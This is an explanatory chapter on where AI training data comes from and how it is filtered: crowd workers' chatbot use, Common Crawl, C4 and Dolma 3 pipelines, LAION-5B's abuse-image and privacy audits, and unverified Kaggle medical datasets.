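If all three workers paste the question into the same chatbot, they will probably submit the same answer, so their agreement adds little evidence that the answer is right. The chatbot's answer may still be better than their own. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) cites early studies in which language models labelled data better than crowd workers did. But a researcher who wanted human judgements hasn't received them.

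Veselovsky and colleagues tested how common this was by paying 44 Mechanical Turk workers a dollar per summary to condense abstracts of medical papers. They trained a classifier to distinguish summaries people had written for an earlier study from summaries generated with ChatGPT. It attributed 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) to a language model, or 15 (33%) at a 98% confidence threshold. With so few summaries, the confidence intervals for the two estimates run from 20% to 61%. Five workers typed their summaries without pasting anything, and the stricter version of the classifier correctly classified all of their summaries as human-written. The researchers deliberately chose a task that was tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, so the result is a poor guide to simpler jobs such as selecting pictures of cats.

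More recent measurements of language model use differ greatly between platforms. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave a five-minute survey about drones and privacy to about 50 people each on Mechanical Turk and Prolific, a platform for research studies. They judged from typing records and the answers that more than 80% of the Mechanical Turk group had used a language model for at least one written answer, compared with under 10% on Prolific. They could not confirm individual cases. They found no sign of AI use in another Prolific group that they had asked not to use it.

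Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, observed workers' use of AI more directly. They obtained the chat histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched them to 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. The workers used ChatGPT for 1% of the submissions, and that share did not rise over the period. About two thirds of them used it for at least one submission, but 21 people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Researchers approved nearly all the assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 for which the instructions clearly banned AI and a payment decision was recorded.

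The true rate could be higher, because three quarters of the workers also used other AI services and Sehgal and colleagues did not collect those records. It could also be lower among Prolific workers in general, many of whom use ChatGPT less. The submissions were for research studies, so the 1% is weak evidence about people who label training data for a living.

Amazon announced in August 2026 that it would close Mechanical Turk on 30 September, after 21 years, and gave no specific reason, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026). AI companies now get much of their human feedback through firms such as Mercor and Surge, which recruit programmers, lawyers and other professionals to write and grade material. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* reports that Mercor claims to accept 1–2% of applicants.

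Stricter recruitment has not stopped workers from using chatbots. *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, in the International Business Times, reports on a 404 Media investigation in which contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers said colleagues had been fired for using AI. Reviewers check the work for signs such as repetitive phrasing or unusual speed, but are not allowed to use AI detectors, which their guidelines describe as unreliable. Another contractor, who had trained models for several companies, admitted to sometimes choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one.

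## Common Crawl and C4: web text selected by automatic filters

*Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001) gave language researchers a good reason to look beyond small, checked corpora. In it, Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft studied how to choose between commonly confused words, such as "then" and "than". The task needs no annotators because edited text already has the right word in place, so Banko and Brill could train on as much of it as they could collect. Most researchers at the time worked with a million words or fewer. They used up to a billion, and the methods they tried kept improving. The choice of method mattered less than the amount of text, and Banko and Brill suggested that the field reconsider how it divided its money between designing algorithms and collecting data.

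Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira of Google extended the argument to unedited text in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009). Banko and Brill had used news, literature and other mostly edited prose, in which someone had usually corrected errors such as "then" for "than". The Google paper's example was a set of word-sequence counts that the company had compiled from a trillion words of web pages. Halevy, Norvig and Pereira admitted that the pages were full of fragments and spelling mistakes, and that the collection lacked the hand-corrected grammatical tags of the Brown Corpus. But it was a million times larger than Brown, and they thought this outweighed its faults. They were largely right about learning how people write, but neither paper tested whether a larger collection is also a better source of facts.

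With large language models, more text became a requirement rather than a preference. A 2022 study from DeepMind found that developers should increase a model's training text in step with its size. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) points out that, by this rule, a model as big as OpenAI's GPT-3 needs at least 3.5 trillion tokens. That is about 580,000 times the size of the Penn Treebank and ten times the size of the largest public English datasets of the time.

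### What Common Crawl collects

Developers got most of this text from Common Crawl, an archive set up for other purposes. Gil Elbaz started it in 2007, after leaving Google, because he feared that Google's store of web data would give it a monopoly on innovation. He wanted researchers and small companies to have similar data. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) draws on interviews with the archive's director and its main crawl engineer. Common Crawl had one employee around the time GPT-3 came out in 2020 and now has about 18. It cites a finding that at least 64% of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 were trained on filtered versions of its data.

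The crawler's preference for well-linked sites comes from a score called harmonic centrality:

score of a site = sum of 1/d over all other sites

Here d is the number of links on the shortest route from another site. If three sites link directly to a gardening site and ten more are two links away, the gardening site scores 3 + 10 × ½ = 8. Sites with higher scores are more likely to be included in a crawl, and more of their pages are included. The crawler also gives priority to addresses that are new or that it hasn't visited for a while. In August 2023 its list had 25 billion addresses, and each monthly crawl stopped at about three billion. The director told Baack that a crawl ten times as large would bring in more junk.

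Common Crawl's archive leaves out much of the web, and the staff told Baack that the common description of it as a copy of the internet is false. The archive has few PDFs or images, and each crawl takes only some of Wikipedia's articles. Facebook and other big social networks have blocked the crawler for years, and a growing number of publishers, including the *New York Times*, now block it. Most of the text is English, partly because the crawler runs from the United States and multilingual sites tend to send it their English version. About half of the addresses in each monthly crawl have appeared in an earlier one.

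They also explained that they don't remove offensive pages because some users need them, for example to measure how common hate speech is in a particular country. The director therefore thought that each user should decide what to exclude. Staff do intervene manually when the crawler gets stuck in a network of junk pages. Jo and Gebru (2020), in *Lessons from Archives*, place web crawling at the "laissez-faire" end of a scale. At the other end are historical archives, where full-time curators weigh each acquisition against a written statement of the archive's purpose.

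### Votes, rules and a list of bad words

OpenAI relied on users of the forum site Reddit to select training data for GPT-2, its 2019 language model. It built a dataset called WebText from pages they had linked to, keeping only links with a score of at least three. OpenAI took the score as a sign that readers had found a page interesting, educational or just funny. Of these, only educational value has much to do with accuracy.

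Other developers then used those votes to select pages that Reddit users had never seen. The research group EleutherAI made an open imitation, OpenWebText2, and trained a classifier to find pages in Common Crawl that resembled it. According to Baack, the group set the required degree of resemblance to get the amount of text it needed. He objects that Reddit's users are a fairly uniform group and include toxic communities. OpenAI did something similar for GPT-3. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that filtering for similarity and removing duplicates cut 45 terabytes of compressed Common Crawl text to 570 gigabytes. The remaining text made up 60% of the model's training data.

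Google made C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, by applying written rules to the April 2019 crawl. A program deleted every line that had fewer than three words or didn't end in a punctuation mark such as a full stop. It dropped pages with fewer than five sentences, pages with "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text, and pages that a language detector rated less than 99% likely to be English. It also dropped any page with a word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which its makers had compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

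Dodge and colleagues counted 395 million pages that passed all the other rules, and the word list reduced them to 365 million. It removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, which fell from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion. The removed pages were on average more than three times as long as those that stayed. One listed word was enough to remove a page, and a long page is more likely to contain one.

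### What was in C4, and what the filters removed

Google had published the program for making C4 but not the text, and running the program cost thousands of dollars. Dodge and colleagues, most of them at the institute that later made Dolma, put a searchable copy online and examined it.

The largest single source of text in C4 was Google Patents. Wikipedia and big newspapers also ranked high, as expected, but C4 also had almost 34 million tokens from US military websites. In a sample of pages, about half came from servers in the United States. India, with one of the world's largest English-speaking populations, had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria had 0.03%. Many site owners rent servers abroad, so a server's location is weak evidence of where an author lives, but this practice is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

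Some of the patents in C4 were machine-translated into English by Google Patents. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require another language, though the machine-translated share may be smaller because applicants can sometimes supply a translation. Some older patents were first converted from scanned pages to text by software that often misspells or skips words, and then machine-translated. C4's language rule didn't remove this material because it was in English. Dodge and colleagues correctly expected the machine-written share of web text to grow.

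C4 also contains answers to tests that researchers use to compare models. In XSum, a test of summarising news articles, the correct summary appears word for word in C4 for 15% of the items. In another summarising test, the figure is 25%. A model that has memorised these summaries can repeat them without having learned to summarise, so its score will be too high. More than half of the sentences in QNLI, another test, are in C4 because they came from Wikipedia, but the answers are not, so the harm is less clear.

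To look for effects on models, Dodge and colleagues asked a system built on a C4-trained model 294,000 questions. Each question described two people of different ethnicities and asked, for example, which was a bad driver. The system's answers were among the most favourable for "Jewish" and the least favourable for "Arab". In C4 itself, 73% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 66% near "Arab", though the corpus's Al Jazeera articles showed no gap. This is consistent with the model having picked up the bias from the text, but Dodge and colleagues did not train a model on altered text to confirm it.

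The word list did the most obvious damage. Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed pages by vocabulary, and only 31% fell into mostly sexual groups. Other groups dealt with medicine, science, law and politics. The list was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. The researchers read a sample of these pages and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be harmless. Most of the pages they read were the kind the list was meant to catch, but many were about subjects such as same-sex marriage.

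Dodge and colleagues then used a program to estimate each page's dialect. The word list removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6% of those in White-aligned English. The program was trained on tweets and may treat slang and swearing as signs of dialect, which would inflate the first two figures. African American English accounted for just 0.07% of the remaining pages. The researchers recommended that developers stop using such word lists.

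### One page goes through Dolma 3

Filtering has become more elaborate since then. Dolma 3 is the 2025 successor to Dolma, and Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe its pipeline in enough detail to follow a single page through it. Take a page about edible mushrooms by a clear and friendly writer who states that death caps are safe once cooked. (They are not, because cooking doesn't destroy the poison.)

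The pipeline starts with 252.6 billion saved pages from 104 crawls. A program first extracts the main text and discards menus and page code. *DataComp-LM* (2024) introduced DCLM, the pipeline that Dolma 3 largely follows. The paper compared two extraction programs with the plain text that Common Crawl supplies, and both programs raised benchmark scores by at least 2.5 points.

Then come the rules and the removal of duplicates:

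| Step | What it detects | Share of original pages removed |
|---|---|---|
| Address blocklist | banned words in the web address | 0.9% |
| Length | very short or very long pages | 40.4% |
| Symbols | too few letters and digits | 22.1% |
| Repetition | the same text over and over within a page | 12.5% |
| Line clean-up | lines of numbers, or stock phrases such as "items in cart" | 2.8% |
| Language | pages that are probably not English | 2.4% |
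| Sentences | pages with few sentences or many odd ones | 3.7% |
| Exact duplicates | identical pages | about 10% |
| Near-duplicates | almost identical pages | about 1% |

The mushroom page satisfies all of these rules. Its address looks harmless, its length is normal, and it is written in proper English sentences. It would also have passed if it had said that death caps are deadly.

To find near-duplicates, the pipeline breaks each page into overlapping sequences of five tokens. The similarity s of two pages is the number of sequences they share, divided by the number that occur in either. Nobody could compare nearly 13 billion pages pair by pair, so a method called MinHash gives each page 26 short fingerprints, each made of 11 values. Two pages agree on any one value with probability s, so the chance that they share at least one whole fingerprint is

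1 − (1 − s¹¹)²⁶

That comes to 90% for pages with a similarity of 0.8 and about 1% for pages with a similarity of 0.5. The pipeline runs a second, stricter check on the matches and keeps the most recently crawled copy. If forty websites have copied the mushroom page, one copy should remain, but forty pages that make the same mistake in different words can all stay. Removing duplicates affects true statements in the same way, so forty copies of a poison centre's warning would also be reduced to one.

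The last step in this stage removes long passages that recur across pages, leaving 9.7 billion pages, less than 4% of the original number. The rule-based filtering cost about $11,300 in computing time, or about a dollar for every 22 million original pages.

Next, a classifier gives each page a quality score based on its words and short phrases. Ettinger and colleagues trained it to tell good examples from ordinary web text. One set of good examples came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and the other three consist mostly of chatbot answers or conversations between people and chatbots. A high score therefore means a page reads like a helpful reply to a question. The friendly mushroom page would probably score well, perhaps better than a toxicologist's terse table of poisonous species.

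Within each of 24 topics, the pipeline discards the lowest-scoring 40% of the text and repeats the highest-scoring text up to seven times. If a page got the top score for its style, the model could therefore train on its claim about death caps seven times.

Ettinger and colleagues chose their text partly for its effect on benchmark scores. To decide how much to take from each topic, they trained many tiny models on different mixtures and measured how well each one predicted the answers to benchmark questions. They then calculated which mixture should do best, and it favoured science, mathematics and software.

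No step in this pipeline compares a page's claims with another source. In a footnote, *Dolma* (2024), itself a dataset paper, calls "quality filter" a poor description because such filters select text by inherently ideological criteria. The filters also don't reliably stop people from planting text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a small share of planted web comments would get through.

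Developers could check more than they do. For the academic PDFs in Dolma 3, Ettinger and colleagues used a language model to check the first page of each document for private information, and removed 4.9% of more than 150 million files based on the results. They didn't use one to look for false statements. That would be much harder, because a model can often recognise a bank statement from its first page but needs reliable knowledge of mushrooms to judge a claim about them.

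### Why developers still prefer filtered web text

Developers had evidence that this approach works. Until 2023 most of them believed that a good model needed books, technical papers and similar sources as well as web text. Penedo and colleagues, who were building the Falcon models for an institute in Abu Dhabi, tested this belief with RefinedWeb, a dataset of five trillion tokens taken entirely from Common Crawl. Because the C4 audit had shown how filters can introduce bias, they used simple rules instead of trained quality classifiers. They also left out Wikipedia and other well-regarded sites because they expected users to add those separately, which made the test harder for the web text.

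They trained small models that differed only in their data and averaged their accuracy on six benchmarks. Random guessing would score 37.5%.

| Training data | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile, a mixture of books, papers, web pages and other sources | 53.4% | 57.9% |
| C4 | 55.7% | 59.6% |
| RefinedWeb before filtering | 52.7% | 57.4% |
| RefinedWeb after filtering | 54.3% | 58.2% |
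| RefinedWeb after filtering and removal of duplicates | 56.2% | 59.8% |

In a second experiment, models trained on 350 billion tokens of RefinedWeb matched the performance of GPT-3 models with a similar number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

RefinedWeb's lead over The Pile came partly from better cleaning. When Penedo and colleagues applied their filters and duplicate removal to The Pile, the score of the smaller model trained on it rose from 53.4% to 55.2%, and RefinedWeb's lead shrank from 2.8 points to 1. Web text still scored higher, and there is far more of it.

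The comparison also used "curated" loosely. EleutherAI had chosen The Pile's sources, but nobody had checked its items one by one, as phoneticians had checked TIMIT. RefinedWeb beat a mixture of large, mostly unread collections, and the experiment doesn't show how it would compare with trillions of tokens of checked text, because no such dataset exists. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) reports that the Falcon team still took 16% of the final models' training data from chosen sources and the other 84% from the web.

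By 2026, researchers were mostly comparing one way of filtering the web with another. *FLUX* (2026) trained models with three billion parameters on 60 billion tokens each. Models trained on data from its own pipeline averaged 51.9% on nine benchmarks, compared with 50.5% for DCLM and 48.8% for FineWeb, another popular filtered version of Common Crawl. *Data Darwinism Part II* (2026) had an AI system design the cleaning strategies, and the resulting dataset beat DCLM by 1.7 points on 18 benchmarks. Better filtering still produces better models, at least at this size.

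Higher benchmark scores are some evidence that the training text is accurate, since a model trained on pages that regularly got common facts wrong would do badly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects. But many benchmarks test other things, such as picking a sensible ending for a story. *FLUX* reports MMLU scores of 32.1% for its pipeline and 32.0% for DCLM, where guessing gets 25%, so almost none of its pipeline's overall lead came from MMLU.

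Benchmarks are also far too small to reveal rare errors. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, while Dolma 3's web pool has 9.7 billion pages. Unless one of those questions concerns death caps, a developer could remove the mushroom page or repeat it seven times without visibly changing the score.

Developers can raise one benchmark score while lowering another. At a later stage of training, Ettinger and colleagues added synthetic problems modelled on the training questions of a mathematics benchmark. The model's score on that benchmark rose by 13 points while its MMLU score fell by about two, an effect they call "overcooking".

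## LAION-5B: five billion image links that nobody had checked

Common Crawl saves few images, but the web pages in its archive contain the addresses of billions of them. LAION, a German non-profit, used these addresses to build two datasets of image links and captions for training image models. LAION-400M, released in 2021, has about 414 million pairs, and LAION-5B, released in 2022, has 5.85 billion. The volunteers who built them wanted to give other researchers the kind of large dataset that a few companies already had. OpenAI had trained CLIP, a model that judges how well a picture fits a piece of text, on 400 million pairs, and Google had trained a similar model on 6.6 billion, but neither company released its data.

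### Matching pictures to captions

*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how a program collected the pairs by searching Common Crawl's records for image tags, the page code that specifies which picture a browser should show. It kept the tags that had alt text, a description that website owners can add for blind visitors who use screen readers. Many owners write none, and some fill it with keywords to attract search engines. The program then downloaded the pictures and dropped any with alt text under five characters or a file under five kilobytes.

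CLIP scored the remaining pairs. It turns the picture into a list of numbers, a, and the caption into another list of the same length, b. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the lists when drawn as arrows. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the score is 24/25, or 0.96. Arrows at right angles score 0. LAION discarded English pairs that scored below 0.28 and all others that scored below 0.26. This removed about 90% of some 50 billion candidates, a pool far larger than the 160 million images ImageNet's workers had looked at.

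The score measures only whether a caption fits its picture, so an illegal photograph with an accurate caption can pass. LAION used CLIP in a separate step to remove illegal images. Another classifier estimated how likely each picture was to be sexually explicit. LAION kept the flagged pictures, about 3% of the total, and published its estimates so that users could decide whether to exclude them. The team looked at samples and overall statistics but did not check every entry.

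The pairs were good enough for training. Schuhmann and colleagues trained a small version of CLIP on LAION-400M, and it correctly classified 62.9% of ImageNet's test photographs without having trained on ImageNet's labels. OpenAI's original scored 63.3%. A larger version trailed OpenAI's by 2.8 points, and training on LAION-5B's 2.3 billion English pairs nearly closed that gap.

### Why LAION published only links

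LAION deleted the images after scoring them. In *Questions, answered*, LAION describes its datasets as "simply indexes to the internet" and tells researchers to download the images themselves. LAION said the collection was too big to archive, and it did not own the copyright in the images. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Do Data Owners Say No?* that publishing links lets a curator avoid hosting the images and any copyright claims that hosting might bring.

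Each downloader makes the copies instead, which takes about a week with ten computers. Downloaders then possess whatever the links lead to and must comply with the terms of the websites they copy from. Lee and colleagues warn that downloaders may not realise this, because a published dataset gives the impression that its makers have already dealt with such problems.

In the datasheet for LAION-5B, LAION approved the dataset for academic research only and called using it unmodified for commercial products "neither safe nor responsible". But the licence on the list of links allowed commercial use, and a user called adamhrv complained in *Suggestion*, on the hosting site Hugging Face, that people mistook it for a licence to the images. Stability AI had funded both LAION-5B and Stable Diffusion, a publicly available image generator that the paper introducing LAION-5B cited as evidence of the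 dataset's value.

The University of Washington's ethics office said the project needed no formal review because the pictures were public and the researchers did not interact with the people in them. Ethics reviewers for the NeurIPS conference found no serious issues. Both decisions concerned the project's methods, and nobody had gone through the pictures.

### The audits of 2021 and 2023

*Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) examined LAION-400M within weeks of its release. Searches for ordinary words such as "Latina" and "aunty" on LAION's search page returned pornography, including depictions of sexual violence. LAION had estimated that less than 1% of the dataset was explicit.

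The search engine might have been favouring such pictures, so they also searched the captions directly. Of the 34,516 captions with "Desi", a word for people from the Indian subcontinent, 34% had a term such as "porn" or "sex" in the caption or web address. LAION's software had rated 79% of these pictures as unlikely to be explicit. Both percentages are rough because the list of terms included "hot", which a simple text search also finds in "photo" and "hotel". But the pictures on the search page already showed that the filters had let pornography through.

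LAION had described LAION-400M as "non-curated" from the start. For LAION-5B, it improved the classifiers but still labelled offensive images instead of removing them, so that researchers could use them to study filtering.

The next audit looked for child sexual abuse material. Fortune (2023) reports that David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory began work in September 2023 after a tip from a researcher who had seen suspicious keywords in a dataset's captions. Child-protection organisations keep databases of hashes, short fingerprints computed from known illegal pictures, so a program can recognise a known picture without anyone looking at it. A cryptographic hash identifies only exact copies of a file, while Microsoft's PhotoDNA also finds similar versions.

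Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, used both kinds of hash, and also used classifiers and searches for similar pictures to find candidates not yet in the databases. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers viewed no abuse images. They reported matches to the US clearing house for such material, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where it could.

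Thiel found more than 3,000 suspected items, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that he examined 32 million entries, about half a percent of the dataset, and considered the total a significant undercount.

LAION already had a strong clue to where these pictures were. It had published the links with its own classifier's scores for explicit content, and it later found that most of these pictures had scored above 0.95 out of 1. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports that developers had also been pointing out some of the images in online forums since April, and 404 Media found public chats in which LAION's leaders discussed the possibility that their datasets contained such material.

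### The withdrawal and what it could not reach

LAION took its datasets offline on 19 December 2023. LAION (2023) said it had used rigorous filters and was already working with the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks abuse material. It later complained that it had learned of the findings from Bloomberg a day before publication, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. The complaint is fair, because earlier notice would have let LAION remove the links sooner.

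A cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, appeared in August 2024. LAION (2024) reports comparing the dataset with more than 16 million hashes from the British and Canadian organisations, and others from Thiel, and removing 2,236 matching links. It did not have to open the links because it had computed hashes of its images in early 2023 to guard against linked content changing after publication. It also removed about 65 million entries that combined a very high score for explicit content with suspicious keywords, and a stricter version left out 176 million.

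LAION called 2,236 an upper bound and on that basis rejected claims of many thousands of such links. Many of the 2,236 were probably dead, but the bound covers only pictures that the organisations already knew about, because a new picture has no hash in their databases. LAION's own hashes were also cryptographic, so the comparison could have missed a resized copy of a known picture.

People who had downloaded the old dataset could compare it with the new one and delete every entry missing from the new version. Tens of millions of entries were missing, most of them harmless, so the comparison did not reveal which few led to illegal pictures. LAION could only urge people to delete the entries, because it could not force them to or even find everyone who had a copy.

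Removing a picture's influence from trained models was even harder. Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen had all trained on parts of LAION's datasets. Gulf News reports that Google had also used LAION data for its Parti image generator, and that nobody could tell which other companies had done the same. Deleting a link does not undo the picture's effect on a trained model, and that effect is mixed with those of billions of other pictures. A developer could train a new model without the picture but could not retrieve copies of the old model that other people had downloaded.

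Models can also reproduce some of their training images. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which researchers gave Stable Diffusion and Imagen captions from the training data and got back images almost identical to the originals. Thiel's count does not show how much the abuse material contributed to what these models can generate, which is harder to establish.

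Human Rights Watch (2024) raised the same problem about ordinary family photographs. It reviewed fewer than 6,000 entries, less than 0.0001% of LAION-5B, and found pictures of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children. Some included details that made the children easy to trace. LAION doubted that all the links it received exposed private information but removed them anyway. The removal did not change models that had already been trained on the pictures.

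### Personal details in CommonPool

Researchers released DataComp CommonPool in April 2023 as a successor to LAION-5B. It has 12.8 billion image-text pairs, also from Common Crawl, and users had downloaded it more than two million times by 2025. Its makers filtered out explicit content and supplied a tool that blurs faces during download, so it is a fair test of whether more careful automatic cleaning is enough.

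In April 2025, Hong and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1% of the dataset, or 12.8 million entries. About a fifth of the links no longer worked. They used software to read the text inside pictures and flag possible names, addresses and identity numbers. The software often mistook random digits for account numbers, so the researchers inspected flagged items themselves before counting them. They found credit cards with security codes, passports, driving licences, US social security numbers and children's birth certificates.

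They counted résumés most carefully. A keyword search found 3,634 pictures that they could download, and 805 of these showed a readable résumé or cover letter that did not look fake. For 168 of them, the researchers found a LinkedIn profile or other public page that matched the document in at least three details. Since the sample was a thousandth of the dataset, the full set should contain about

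168 × 1,000 = 168,000

such pictures, with a margin of error from 136,000 to 200,000. The true total is probably higher, because the search covered only English keywords and many people have no public profile. Some of the résumés listed a disability, a criminal record or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

The researchers tested the face blurring by running a second face detector, from Amazon, on 100,000 random pictures. In 1,445 of them it found a face where CommonPool's detector had found none. The researchers checked these by eye and confirmed 854 human faces. The rest were drawings or mistakes. Scaled up, that gives

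854 ÷ 100,000 × 12.8 billion ≈ 109 million

pictures with unblurred faces, or between 100 and 119 million with the margin of error. Most of the faces were smaller than 20 by 20 pixels, which makes them hard to identify, but some were clear and came with a name. Users can also switch the blurring off, and the published coordinates of each detected face make it easy to cut the faces out.

LAION had told people who found private pictures of themselves in its dataset to ask the host website to delete them, which would break the link. This remedy is unreliable when an image has been copied to other sites. Twenty of the 168 résumés appeared on more than one image-hosting site, and their owners may never have heard of some of those sites.

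### How an owner's refusal gets lost

Suppose a photographer puts a picture on her own website, whose terms of use forbid copying by programs. As with many websites, the picture file is stored on a rented server at a different address. The program that builds the dataset reads the image tag and saves the file's address and the caption, but not the address of the page. A downloader who wants to follow her terms gets a link to a server owned by a company such as Amazon, whose terms are unrelated to hers.

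Lee and colleagues looked for such refusals in CommonPool. The 50 most common sources supplied about 45% of the English-language entries they could download. About 60% of the entries from those sources came from sites whose terms forbid scraping, the automatic copying of content. A site's terms may not match the wishes of the people who post there, such as a photographer on Pinterest. Nearly half of the entries from the top sources came from storage or website-hosting companies, where the owner's terms are hard to find without the missing page address.

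Lee and colleagues found 1.22 million copyright notices among the English entries in a 1% sample, which suggests about 122 million in the whole dataset. Most were in the metadata that cameras and editing programs store in image files. A copyright notice is not a specific refusal of AI training, but it makes it hard for a user to claim they didn't know the image was copyrighted.

Programs can miss watermarks that people can see. LAION-5B came with a score for how likely each picture was to have a watermark, and Lee and colleagues tested the score on 1,308 pictures they had labelled. At the usual threshold, it caught only 51% of the watermarked pictures, and about two thirds of the pictures it flagged had no watermark.

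Website owners can also list unwelcome crawlers in a file called robots.txt. Common Crawl obeys these files, but many owners added their bans after it had saved their pages. Sites that now ban its crawler entirely account for about 15% of the entries from the 50 largest sources. The published links still lead downloaders to those sites. CommonPool's download tool does not identify itself as an AI crawler by default, so a ban on OpenAI's crawler does not stop someone from using the tool to collect the same pictures for training. The tool does skip images that have a refusal attached, but an owner would have to attach one to every picture.

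### Open and closed datasets

Outsiders could do these audits because LAION and the makers of CommonPool had published their lists. LAION compares open datasets to open-source software, where anyone can find a fault and help fix it. Human Rights Watch is critical of LAION but agrees that LAION's openness made the investigation possible, and points out that companies' private datasets go unexamined. Nobody outside OpenAI can search the 400 million pairs behind the original CLIP. Stanford scanned only LAION's data, so its findings are not evidence that LAION's collection was worse than the closed ones.

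Critics object that LAION published first and left the checking to others. Birhane and colleagues call this "Crawl over Curate" and attribute it to a belief that a large enough dataset makes up for its noise. Size can make up for scattered wrong captions, but it doesn't protect the people in the pictures, since a photograph of someone's passport exposes that person however many harmless pictures the dataset also contains.

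People could not have looked at all five billion pictures, but LAION could have compared the pictures' hashes with those of known illegal images if child-protection organisations had shared their databases before the release instead of in 2024. It could then have removed the matching links and still published the rest for others to inspect. Instead, the check came after companies had trained image generators on the data. LAION now recommends hash comparison to anyone who builds a dataset from the web.

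Audits of open datasets may also encourage secrecy. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that fear of legal trouble could lead developers to disclose even less, although many already disclosed very little. The training data summaries that the EU now requires do not let outsiders search the pictures.

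## Health datasets of unknown origin on Kaggle

Researchers have trusted much smaller datasets as readily as LAION-5B, which was too big for anyone to look through. Dozens of teams trained medical models on a collection of 2,900 photographs without establishing that the children labeled as having a condition actually had it. One person could look through that collection in about four hours, at five seconds a picture. Other teams used a table of health records for some 5,000 people without establishing that the people were real.

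Both datasets came from Kaggle, a Google-owned website where people practise machine learning, enter competitions and share data. Kaggle has more than 550,000 datasets and 28 million users, according to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*. Anyone can upload a file, and Kaggle relies on the uploader to describe where it came from. Institutional archives validate new data before adding it. The Manitoba Centre for Health Policy, for example, pays full-time staff to do this (Dominy, 2026, *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset*), much as phoneticians rechecked TIMIT before its release.

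Without such staff, visitors have to judge a dataset by other signs, and popularity is the easiest to see. Kaggle gives badges and a higher ranking to people who upload popular datasets. But a download count measures only how many times people fetched a file, and many of Kaggle's users are students who need something to practise on.

### Children's faces labelled autistic or not

Gerald Piosenka, a retired engineer, made the collection of faces in 2019. According to The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks*, he downloaded more than 2,900 photographs of children from websites about autism and labelled half of them autistic and half not. Dorothy Bishop, a developmental neuropsychologist at Oxford, pointed out that nobody could confirm any of the labels without identifying the children. Anyone can check an MNIST label by looking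 at the digit, but a photograph of a child doesn't show the behaviour that clinicians assess to diagnose autism.

Bishop also objected that the photographs of the children varied in pose, expression and lighting, which would make any real difference between the faces harder to detect. Yet *Artificial Intelligence in Autism Spectrum Disorder Diagnosis*, a review that cites more than a dozen studies using the Kaggle photographs, reports accuracies of 85% to 98% for neural networks that classify faces. It describes the collection as comprehensive and suitable for "robust analysis".

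Such high scores on untidy pictures should have made people suspicious. If the two halves of the collection came from different kinds of web page, a model could have told them apart by background, cropping or image quality, like the model that associated cows with grass. This is a guess, but testing on other photographs from the same collection can't rule it out.

When a Kaggle user raised the issue of consent, Piosenka replied that the pictures were public and that nothing could be more ethical than helping to detect autism early. Kaggle removed the dataset for breaking its terms of service, as Piosenka mentioned in a May 2022 comment. But he put the files on Google Drive, and two other Kaggle users posted what appear to be copies.

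Springer Nature, a large scientific publisher, encountered the problem in November 2025. Its research integrity team was about to investigate one paper when Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse, reported another for "tortured phrases", odd substitutes for standard terms that can indicate machine-written text. Both papers turned out to use Piosenka's photographs, although at least one had come to the team's attention for reasons unrelated to its data.

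Springer Nature then searched its own publications and decided to retract 38 papers, conference proceedings and book chapters. It is removing the text of all but one, leaving only details such as the title and the retraction notice. The Transmitter searched Google Scholar and found at least 90 publications that cite some version of the dataset, 25 of them in journals of the engineering society IEEE. Dominy writes that over 90 papers "incorporated" the data, but a search for citations can't establish that they all used it.

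Other publishers have been slower. In October 2026, MDPI retracted and removed a 2021 paper on detecting autistic children by facial recognition. The retraction notice, *RETRACTED* (Akter, Ali and colleagues, 2026), cites the unreliability of the paper's dataset and a lack of evidence that the children's guardians had consented. The researchers disagreed with the decision. *AI-driven neuroanalytic modeling for mental health*, published in June 2026, uses a training set of 2,936 faces of autistic and non-autistic children, which it calls "widely used".

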